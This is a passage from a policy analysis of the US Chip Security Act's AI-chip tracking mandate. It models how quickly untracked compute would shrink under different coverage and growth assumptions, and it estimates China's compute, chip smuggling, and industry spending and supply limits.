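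The reporting duty has weakened in stages. In the committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, the rule still "includes" a reporting requirement, but in the June text it "may include" one. A Reuters explainer in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* nevertheless describes the bill as requiring chipmakers to tell the government about suspected diversion. Either the negotiators restored the duty or the explainer follows an older version of the bill.

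The June text also changed what counts as tracking. Commerce could accept pings from a landmark server, periodic audits at the approved site, or periodic statements from a trustworthy owner that all its chips are accounted for. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated two months after the bill's introduction, had already listed audits and owners' certifications alongside pings.

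Huizenga's text doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware, demand a kill switch, or apply the rules to chips inside the United States. Keeping a registry of each exported chip's location and current user is optional. Commerce could also reduce the mandate's reach to zero by waiving the requirements in full, if it found that they harmed American competitiveness and national security and that its other export powers couldn't deal with competition from foreign chips outside the rules.

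### Where the bill stands

As of early December 2026, the Act is close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the bill in the final defence package. House and Senate leaders had already approved it. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the bill had undergone "minimal changes".

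The package still has to pass both chambers, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Act has also come through the talks that reconcile the House and Senate versions, which is when the White House typically lobbies for final changes. Last year Nvidia, with White House backing, led a successful effort to strip a different chip bill from the defence package. The politics have shifted since then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes the renewed push for chip controls to a scandal at Nvidia in November, which brought bipartisan criticism of how the government has policed sales to China.

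If the negotiators left the one-year deadline alone and the president signs the package in December, Commerce must require tracking by December 2027.

### An export-only duty misses most new compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, mainly from customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If future chips go to the same places, a law that applies only to chips sent or transferred abroad would reach less than 28% of new compute.

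The true figure is probably closer to 18%, which leaves out China entirely. China's 10% includes chips it makes itself and chips brought in by smugglers, who would not comply with the new law either. Counting any chips China still imports legally would raise the figure slightly.

With a reach of 28%, the formula implies that at least 72% of world compute would stay untracked, however fast the industry grew and however long the law remained in force. Tighter export rules could reduce the reach. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. If companies respond by installing more of their chips in the United States, a larger share of new compute will fall outside the tracking law.

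The Act is meant to catch chips on their way to China, so this isn't really a failure of the Act. The relevant total for that purpose is the compute that companies legally export. If it also grows 2.5-fold a year and the checks work, untracked chips fall to 10% of it in the usual two and a half years. The US government can also order inspections of chips in the US without any tracking device. But anyone who wants to oversee AI development as a whole, or to show another government that no large training run is hidden, needs to know about the 72% as well.

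The anti-smuggling case also has a gap. When a trader buys servers for a data centre in Texas, the law does not require anyone to track the chips. It requires a tracking mechanism before those chips go abroad, but a smuggler would not declare the shipment.

### What a duty on every chip would reach

If the United States instead required tracking for every AI chip that an American company designs, wherever the chip ends up, the main gap would be chips designed in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so Huawei's share of the world total must be even smaller. If we assume that all Chinese designers together account for 4%, the mandate would reach about 96% of new AI compute.

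| End of year | Every chip tracked | American-designed chips (c = 96%) | Exports only (c = 28%) | Exports, leaving out China (c = 18%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 42% | 83% | 89% |
| 2028 | 16% | 19% | 76% | 85% |
| 2029 | 6% | 10% | 74% | 83% |
| 2030 | 3% | 6% | 73% | 82% |

These are the shares of world compute that would remain untracked if the duties started in January 2027. Under the broader duty, the untracked share falls to 10% after 3.0 years, about six months later than under a law without gaps. The delay could shrink if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips, in which case Epoch AI thinks its output might fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

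A mandate's reach would depend on its wording almost as much as on the territory it covered. Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres, so a duty that applied only when a chip was sold to a customer could miss them. Google received about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. If the world added 30 million H100e that year at a steadily rising rate, Google's TPUs were roughly 25% of the compute delivered in those three months. A law that exempted them would reach at most about 75% of new compute, and exempting Amazon's chips would lower that share further.

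A duty that begins when a chip leaves the factory avoids this problem. The Chip Security Act also avoids it, at least abroad, because it applies to exports and transfers even without a sale. If Google ships a TPU powerful enough to be on the control list to its own data centre in another country, the Act appears to cover it. Google could probably comply by certifying periodically that it still had the chip.

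Performance thresholds would also exclude some chips, since the export-control entries apply only to chips above certain levels. These weaker chips make up a much smaller share of compute than of chip numbers. If a tenth of new chips fell below the threshold and each had a fifth of the computing power of the others, they would hold only about 2% of new compute. The larger risk is that companies design chips to stay below the threshold, as Nvidia did when it made a weakened chip for China.

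The June text covers products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those on the list, which could widen its reach. It excludes chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards. The exclusion doesn't affect the forecast, because Epoch AI's compute totals also leave out gaming cards, but a buyer could still build a modest cluster from them.

### Doubts about the checks

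A mandate may apply to a chip and still fail to track it. Reach is therefore the share of new compute that the law covers multiplied by the share of that compute on which the checks work. If a law covers 96% of new compute and its checks work on 95% of that, the reach is 91%, and the time for the untracked share to fall to 10% rises from 3.0 years to 4.7. If the checks work on only 90%, the untracked share never falls below about 14%.

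The industry's main objection is that nobody has shown such checks working at scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the bill's lead sponsors in the House, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about it.

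Nvidia's own actions have since made the strongest version of the industry's objection hard to defend. On 30 November the company announced it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It uses communication delays and routine server data to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

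That shows location tracking is possible, but 100,000 GPUs are about half a percent of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world in late 2025. Nvidia was selling that many about every nine days. The existing users also adopted the tool before Nvidia made it compulsory for anyone, mainly to monitor their own machines. They had little reason to fool it, so we can learn almost nothing from their experience about how well it would work against smugglers.

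Precision is a smaller problem. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, puts location accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China. It can't show whether a chip has moved to another building in the same city, so a registry that listed individual data centres would still need inspectors.

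False alarms could be harder to manage. If the law covered 5 million chips abroad and one in a thousand failed its monthly check by accident, Commerce would have 5,000 innocent cases a month among the suspicious ones. The June text allows for this by giving owners a reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before anyone must report a failure.

Supporters of the bill mostly argue that the present system is worse. FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the Act, says in its *Action Alert* (2026) that Commerce's export-control bureau cannot keep up with smuggling on the current scale without technology to help it detect diversion. The group also points out that the committee's bill provided for industry consultation and protected the chips' ordinary functions. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga presents the bill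 as an extension of good practice that some companies already follow.

The bill's flexibility is probably the best answer to the objection that tracking is infeasible. It requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, and a company that can't make pings work could submit to audits. But that flexibility weakens the tracking. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random or at short notice. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow chips to replace missing ones, or move incriminating ones out.

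Even a perfect location check would not detect who is using a chip remotely. Chinese companies have rented computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia instead of buying the chips. A chip in such a data centre would pass every location check even if the export rules were meant to exclude its user. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, deals with such rentals.

### A slow start costs its full length

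Because the model's clock starts only when new chips begin to comply, any time that a law gives companies to prepare adds its full length to the answer:

years from enactment to share f = delay + years from the start of tracking to share f

If a law covering every chip worldwide passes at the end of 2026 and takes effect immediately, the untracked share falls to 10% in July 2029. With the 180-day delay in the original Chip Security Act, it reaches 10% around the end of 2029, and with a one-year delay, in July 2030.

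The untracked stock grows from 50 million H100e to about 79 million after 180 days and 125 million after a year. Under a worldwide law, Congress's change of the deadline from 180 days to a year would therefore leave about 46 million more H100e untracked, nearly as much as all the AI compute in existence at the start of 2027. Under the actual bill, which covers only exports, the earlier deadline would have caught at most 28% of this, or 13 million H100e.

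Commerce may act before these deadlines, and Rehman urges American readers to press it to do so. The stronger mechanisms have a much longer timetable. If Commerce takes two years over its first assessment and two more to impose requirements based on it, companies won't have to comply until about the end of 2030. Chips without the stronger mechanisms wouldn't fall to 10% of total compute until mid-2033, even if the requirement covered every new chip in the world and compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

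A gradual start adds less untracked compute than a full delay of the same length. If compliance rises evenly from none of the new compute to all of it over a year, the untracked stock grows by about 64% during that year, as much as it would during a full delay of six and a half months. The equivalent delay is more than half the phase-in period because companies deliver more compute in the second half of the year than in the first, even though most of the later compute complies.

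### Retrofitting the chips already sold

Retrofitting works in the opposite direction by removing old chips from the untracked total. If owners bring a fraction r of the installed base under tracking, and the mandate reaches all new compute, then

untracked share after t years = (1 − r) × g^(−t)

Retrofitting half of the installed base halves the untracked share at every later date. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it doubles in about nine months, so the untracked share falls to 10% about nine months sooner, after 1.8 years instead of 2.5. This holds even if owners don't install the update until eighteen months into the mandate.

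Retrofitting the newest chips brings the largest gain. Chips from 2026 make up 60% of the installed base in the January 2027 example. Retrofitting only those has the same effect as backdating the mandate to January 2026, so it saves exactly one year.

If the mandate misses some new chips, retrofitting old ones still speeds up coverage, but it cannot reduce the share of compute that stays untracked in the long run. If the mandate reaches 95% of new compute and half of the installed base is retrofitted, the untracked share falls to 10% in 2.4 years instead of 3.2. If the mandate reaches only 90%, the untracked share never quite falls to 10%, even with the retrofit.

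The share of existing chips that could be retrofitted depends on what counts as tracking. A registry could include chips of any age. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. (The similar 72% figure for the United States measures location, not ownership.) If the five companies still held that share when the mandate began and registered all their chips, the untracked share would fall to 10% after 1.2 years, about sixteen months sooner.

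Location verification is harder to add afterwards, but Fleet Intelligence shows that software can provide at least part of it on Nvidia GPUs already in use. James Petrie claims that Nvidia's chips already have the necessary hardware, which suggests that a firmware update could provide the rest, but his claim leaves unclear how many older generations that includes. Even if only Blackwell chips could be retrofitted, updating all of them would save at least the nine months in the example above, because they already made up half of the world's 8-bit compute by mid-2026 and more have arrived since.

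The Chip Security Act could cover some old chips without a separate retrofit programme, because its duty doesn't depend on when a chip was made. If a company in Malaysia resold a three-year-old H100 server to another company there, the sale would count as a transfer within a foreign country, and the chips would need an approved mechanism first. Owners who chose to file statements would have to account for all their covered chips, which seems to include those bought before the law. The bill also doesn't direct Commerce to require new hardware, so any software method developed for a model still on sale could probably run on earlier copies of it.

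Owners would still have to cooperate, and some have good reason to. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers in Southeast Asia get approval for GPUs. The June text adds to this incentive by asking Commerce to recommend looser export controls for chips that carry a security mechanism. Nvidia could also make updates a condition of support or future sales. Buyers of smuggled chips would still refuse, so a retrofit would miss many of the chips that governments most want to find.

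## Would untracked compute shrink as fast in China as in the world as a whole?

The untracked share of compute would almost certainly fall more slowly in China than in the world as a whole. The world's share falls quickly only if companies keep adding large amounts of compute and the mandate tracks nearly all of what they add. China adds compute more slowly, and much of what it adds comes from Chinese designers that no US mandate covers. China's untracked share could still be above 90% when the world's is below 20%.

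The formula with reach also works for a single country or company, where g is the growth of its own stock and c is the share of its own new compute that arrives tracked. The world's untracked share is the average of each holder's untracked share, weighted by how much compute each one has. A few American companies have most of the compute, so the world average mostly reflects their untracked shares.

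### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the world's AI chips among their owners. At the end of 2025, five US companies held about 71% of roughly 20 million H100e:

| Owner | Compute at the end of 2025 | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million H100e | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | 9.2 million H100e | 46% |
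| CoreWeave | 0.85 million H100e | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million H100e | 3% |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.1 million H100e | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | 3.3 million H100e | 17% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the others. It includes smaller cloud companies, smuggled chips, and "sovereign AI" projects, which governments promote to give their countries their own computing capacity.

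The total for the five companies is more reliable than the split between them. Nvidia says roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers as a group, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI divides that revenue using analysts' estimates, mostly from 2024 or early 2025, and adjusts the result to fit the companies' capital spending. Google's lead depends less on these estimates because almost 4 million of its H100e are its own TPUs.

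The five companies' share was 63% in early 2024, so their compute has grown about 7% a year faster than the world's. If that difference held while world compute grew 2.5-fold a year, theirs would grow about 2.7-fold. If every new chip were tracked, the untracked share of their compute would fall to 10% after 2.3 years, compared with 2.5 years for the world as a whole.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out rather than to the customer using them. OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), but cloud companies owned virtually all of it. A registry of owners would therefore list most of OpenAI's computing power under Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

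### Does China have 5% of the world's compute, or 10%?

Chinese companies own just over 5% of world compute according to Epoch AI's ownership data, but its customs-based estimate is that about 10% is in China. The ownership figure covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies acquired openly, so it leaves out smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese designers.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, helps fill the second gap. It estimates that designers such as Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon had supplied about 200,000 H100e between them. Adding the pieces together gives roughly 10%:

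| Chips in China at the end of 2025 | Compute | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought legally | 0.4 million H100e | 2% |
| Huawei chips | 0.7 million H100e | 3.5% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million H100e | 3% |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 0.2 million H100e | 1% |
| Total | about 2 million H100e | about 10% |

The close match may be partly luck, because the customs-based estimate came out about six months after the ownership data and may include more recent deliveries. ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China is slightly lower, at 1.8 million H100e, mainly because it assumes less smuggling. This total is not fully independent, since ChinaTalk takes its Huawei figures and many of its Nvidia figures from Epoch AI.

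### How many chips smugglers have brought in

The smuggling figure is the least certain in the table. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute at the median and more than half at the top of the range.

Some of the evidence comes from indictments and press investigations into chips that allegedly left legal sales channels or went missing. These cases add up to almost 300,000 H100e, and two account for about nine-tenths of the total. Most of the allegations remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but many other cases probably never come to light. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of the trade, and gets a median estimate of 530,000 H100e from this evidence.

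The rest comes from reporting on the market inside China, where journalists have counted sellers and asked how many chips they handle. Multiplying the number of sellers by their likely sales gives a median of about 700,000 H100e. The two results are reasonably close, but some chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

Earlier estimates were lower than Epoch AI's. For 2024 alone, CNAS estimated about 136,000 smuggled chips, or 103,000 H100e, while Epoch AI estimated 159,000 H100e. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e but only 23% higher in number of chips, which means much of the difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption that smugglers brought in newer models. The median of each of these two estimates lies well inside the other's interval.

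These estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled the resale market partly on CNAS's method. The estimates are also sensitive to single events. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after US prosecutors announced one large case.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check on part of the flow. According to Epoch AI, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of them to China. If the whole gap consisted of smuggled AI servers at the prices alleged in the largest case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e, which is well within the total.

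Stopping chip smuggling would do little to lower the share of China's compute that is untracked. If location checks worked perfectly and no more smuggled chips arrived, China would have less compute, but nearly all its new chips would be Chinese-made and also untracked. A government trying to slow China's progress would still count the reduction in compute as a success.

### China's new chips increasingly come from Huawei

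By April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, by Epoch AI's count. The United States had tightened its controls on Nvidia's H20, and official sales had stopped. But that count leaves out smuggled chips, which are overwhelmingly Nvidia's. With those included, China had roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia computing power at the end of 2025, against 0.7 million from Huawei.

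Huawei's position has probably strengthened since then. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. These amount to only 880,000 H100e, because even Huawei's latest chip has about half the peak speed of an H100. Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100e.

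Memory is the main obstacle to faster growth. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor, and Chinese companies are only starting to make it in large quantities. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, about 240,000 use Chinese HBM and 750,000 use slower memory. The other 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile should run out this year.

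Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make around 1 million H100e a year by 2028, hardly more than in 2026. This projection may be too low, because it excludes the slower memory that half of this year's chips use. Growth could also pick up later. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 under an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production.

China's large data centres are far behind the largest elsewhere. When Epoch AI studied Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia in November 2026, it had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100e, up from 19,000 in June 2025, and projects 141,000 in early 2028. The site's computing equipment can draw 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 1.2 kilowatts in March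 2026 at the site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses.

Other Chinese developers are planning sites with Huawei chips. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for a data centre in the same region. The chips would add about 80,000 H100e, roughly as much as Horinger has now. DeepSeek intends to run its models on them and has no current plans to use them for training. The order would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so delivery could take a while.

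A US mandate would cover none of these chips, but foreign governments can still use satellite images of cooling equipment to roughly estimate the total at large sites like Horinger.

### Two holders, one mandate

Suppose an American cloud company and a Chinese one each have 300,000 H100e on 1 January 2027, all untracked. A US mandate then begins to cover every American-designed chip, wherever it goes. Neither company retires any chips.

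The American company buys only tracked chips, and its compute triples every year. CoreWeave grew about that fast in 2025, from roughly 250,000 installed H100e to 781,000. The Chinese company adds 100,000 H100e every year, 90,000 from Chinese designers and 10,000 from tracked American chips that it imports legally. The 10% import share is an assumption. The company is roughly one-tenth the scale of China, which would have close to 3 million H100e by the end of 2026 if Huawei made 880,000 that year and other sources added a little more.

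| End of year | American company's compute | Its untracked share | Chinese company's compute | Its untracked share | World's untracked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 300,000 H100e | 100% | 300,000 H100e | 100% | 100% |
| 2027 | 900,000 H100e | 33% | 400,000 H100e | 98% | 42% |
| 2028 | 2.7 million H100e | 11% | 500,000 H100e | 96% | 19% |
| 2029 | 8.1 million H100e | 4% | 600,000 H100e | 95% | 10% |

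The last column is the earlier forecast for a mandate that reaches 96% of new compute. The American company's untracked share falls to 10% after 2.1 years. The Chinese company's share never falls that far, because nine-tenths of its new compute is untracked, which keeps the share from dropping below 90%. Its untracked compute also grows from 300,000 H100e to 570,000 by the end of 2029, while the American company's stays at 300,000.

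The Chinese company grows more slowly than the American one and buys mostly untracked chips. Its purchases do more than its slow growth to keep its untracked share high. If its compute tripled every year but 90% of its new chips were still untracked, its untracked share would be 90% after three years. If it kept growing slowly but bought only tracked chips, the share would be 50%.

The American case assumes an optimistic growth rate. CoreWeave expects to double its power capacity in 2026, which would raise its compute about 2.2-fold if it filled the new space with Nvidia's B300 chips. At that rate, the untracked share would take 2.9 years to fall to 10%. The case also assumes that the mandate applies inside the United States. The Chip Security Act covers only exports, so all new chips in CoreWeave's American data centres could remain untracked under it.

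A company can also lower its untracked share by selling its old chips. This doesn't reduce untracked compute in the world as a whole, since the buyer's untracked compute rises by the same amount. An inspector comparing companies would need to know where the old chips went.

The contrast between the two companies also casts doubt on an assumption behind the 96% figure for reach, that Chinese designers' output keeps pace with the rest of the world's. If Chinese designers made only a little over 1 million H100e a year in 2027 and 2028, their chips would be about 1% of the compute added worldwide. The world's untracked share would then be about 17% at the end of 2028 instead of 19%, but China's own untracked share would stay close to 100%.

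### What could lower China's share

Large legal imports of tracked chips would reduce China's untracked share fastest. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If the same number arrived in 2027, all tracked, and China started the year with 3 million untracked H100e and made another 1 million untracked, its untracked share would fall to 57% by the end of the year. But its total compute would be 7 million H100e instead of 4 million. Many supporters of chip tracking also want to limit China's compute, so few would want to reduce the untracked share this way.

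Tracked chips might not sell in China. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Nvidia had US licences to export H200s to China but had not begun shipping them by the end of January. Beijing has restricted imports of American chips before, and a built-in location check would give it another reason to do so.

China could also track its own chips, but other governments might not trust a registry run by Beijing. The draft treaty on superintelligence provides for physical inspections, which could help.

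The outlook is better for the chips that Chinese companies use abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that these companies can use about 1 million H100e through the cloud (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), much of it in Southeast Asia. That is more than a third of the compute it thinks China can use. ChinaTalk doubts that communication delays would allow large-scale training on these chips. This seems too pessimistic, since most training traffic is between chips in the same data centre.

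New American chips shipped to these sites would fall under the Chip Security Act. The untracked share of the compute that Chinese companies use could therefore fall faster than the untracked share of the compute inside China, especially if they keep renting more abroad. But location checks can't identify a remote user. ChinaTalk argues for a know-your-customer rule, which would require cloud companies to find out who rents their chips.

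## Which assumptions change the answer most?

The answer depends far more on how fast compute keeps growing after the mandate starts, and how much of the new compute the mandate covers, than on any other assumption. If yearly additions stop growing, untracked chips take more than five years to fall to 10% of compute, instead of two and a half. If owners also never retire a chip, it takes more than fourteen years. If the mandate misses a tenth of new compute, the untracked share never falls to 10%. Plausible errors in the assumed service life or in Epoch AI's sales estimates usually change the date it reaches 10% by only a few months.

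### Three paths for growth

In the basic model, additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, as they have since 2024. The table below compares this assumption with two others, that growth slows and that it stops. All three paths start on 1 January 2027 with the smaller of the two stocks estimated earlier, 40 million untracked H100e, of which 25 million arrived in 2026. Starting with the larger stock, 50 million, of which 30 million arrived in 2026, would hardly change the dates, because the share that arrived in 2026 is almost the same.

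On the slowing path, additions grow 2.5-fold in 2027, 2-fold in 2028, 1.5-fold in 2029 and 1.2-fold a year after that. On the flat path, companies add 25 million H100e every year.

| Untracked share at the end of | Steady 2.5x | Slowing | Flat, no retirement | Flat, six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 39% | 39% | 62% | 62% |
| 2028 | 15% | 18% | 44% | 44% |
| 2029 | 6% | 10% | 35% | 34% |
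| 2030 | 2% | 6% | 29% | 26% |
| 2031 | 1% | 4% | 24% | 17% |
| Years to 10% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.4 | 5.4 |

If growth slows, the untracked share falls to 10% only about five months later, because most of the slowdown comes after tracked chips already make up most AI compute. The slowdown matters much more for stricter targets such as 1%, which takes five years to reach with steady growth but almost eleven with slowing growth.

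If no chips are retired, the 10% mark always arrives when the stock reaches ten times the installed base, here 400 million H100e. The date therefore depends on how soon companies can pay for, build and power that much compute.

### Can companies afford it?

AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending has to grow about 1.9-fold a year for additions to grow 2.5-fold. Spending is still growing almost that fast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue rose 110% over roughly the same period.

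Nvidia's new Rubin chips brought in nearly $20 billion of that revenue in their first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. This makes it more likely that the weaker growth Epoch AI thought it saw earlier in the year was a lull between chip generations.

However, steady growth would soon require enormous sums. Analysts expect, on average, that the largest cloud companies will make $777 billion of capital expenditures in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. If that grew 1.9-fold a year, it would reach about $1.5 trillion in 2027, $2.9 trillion in 2028 and more than $5 trillion in 2029. The analysts instead expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then almost no growth through 2030.

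If spending on compute follows the analysts' forecast and chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective each year, the amount of compute added each year grows about 1.8-fold in 2027 and then 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold a year. In that case, the untracked share falls to 10% after about four and a half years. Additions would grow even if spending stayed flat, because the same money buys more compute each year.

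Past forecasts of AI spending and demand have been too low. Wall Street's forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July (The Next Web 2026, citing figures compiled by Reuters). As of early 2025, TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, expected AI demand to grow 50% a year, and the memory maker SK Hynix expected demand for its AI memory to grow 60%. Component spending by the four main US chip designers then more than doubled, from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, though part of the increase may reflect higher prices. Dean, who cites both companies' expectations, forecast $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026. The four largest spenders now plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, although not all of it is for AI.

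Alphabet also expects its spending to rise significantly in 2027 (Cai and Sriram, 2026, *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*). Amazon expects the same, and some in the industry expect combined spending of $1.3 trillion (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). SpaceX plans to increase its spending from $88 billion this year to $278 billion next year (*Financial Times*, relayed by Finance.ua in *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*).

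The best reason to expect slower growth is that these companies' capital spending is catching up with their own operating cash flow (the cash a business brings in before it invests). Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from spring 2023 to early 2026. Capital spending grew about 70% a year, while operating cash flow grew about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

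That is roughly what happened. In that quarter Amazon spent $33.5 billion more than it brought in, Alphabet $9.1 billion and Meta $2.1 billion, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. The trends had suggested that Alphabet wouldn't spend more than it brought in until early 2027, and Meta not until the third quarter of 2027. One quarter can be misleading, though, and Alphabet's included a $5.2 billion European fine.

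Companies can keep spending by borrowing. The five that Epoch AI studied issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027. FactSet (2026) also describes a shift towards selling shares and leasing equipment. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. But the rating agency S&P doesn't expect the largest spenders' cash flow to recover until 2029, so they would have to rely on lenders for a long time.

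If lenders became unwilling to fund faster growth, spending could grow only as fast as operating cash flow, at 23% a year. With each dollar also buying 30% more compute every year, the amount of compute added annually would still grow 1.6-fold a year, and the untracked share would fall to 10% in just under four years. For annual additions to stay flat while chips keep improving at the usual rate, spending would have to fall by almost a quarter every year, which would take a bust or a legal limit on production.

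### Can factories and power stations keep up?

Spending more on AI chips adds compute only if suppliers can deliver them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the main bottleneck has shifted from advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory on one base, to high-bandwidth memory. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four main US chip designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. After TSMC expanded that capacity, memory became the tighter limit. All three major memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

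The supply of AI compute cannot easily grow faster than the supply of memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory for one H100e of computing power. Its B300 has 288 gigabytes for about 2.5 H100e, or 115 gigabytes per H100e, which is only about a fifth less. Dean expected production of both memory and packaging to double each year, but lowered that estimate to 1.65-fold growth because the parts are getting harder to make. If yearly additions of compute grew at that lower rate from 2027, untracked chips would fall to 10% of AI compute after 3.8 years.

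Nvidia's orders suggest somewhat faster growth in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has committed to $203 billion of purchases from suppliers for the fiscal year that begins in late January. Nvidia's latest gross margin of 74.8% implies that the products it sold last quarter cost about $29 billion to make, or $117 billion a year. The commitments are about 1.7 times that annual figure, before counting any improvement in the chips. Some of the increase may reflect higher memory prices, since Nvidia attributes the latest jump in its commitments mainly to multiyear memory contracts.

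Nvidia is also paying to relieve other bottlenecks. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* describes nearly $3 billion of agreements with the packaging company Amkor and a plan to increase Nvidia's reserved capacity at Kinsus more than 3.5-fold. Kinsus makes substrates, the boards on which chips sit.

After memory, the next limit may be the supply of advanced wafers. The four US designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could grow by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. If their wafer use grew 1.65-fold a year and total capacity grew 15% a year, the rate Dean assumes, they would need all of that capacity by around 2031. The limit would start to slow their growth well before then, which fits Dean's expectation of slower growth after 2027.

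Power is harder to forecast. If the power needed per H100e kept falling at the rate Dean projects, 400 million H100e would draw roughly 140 to 150 gigawatts in 2029, more than twice his figure for all AI data centres at the end of 2027. Microsoft has already cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered data centre capacity late.

A power shortage would slow the growth of total compute, so the untracked share would fall more slowly. But owners short of power would also replace their old, untracked chips sooner, which would partly offset this effect.

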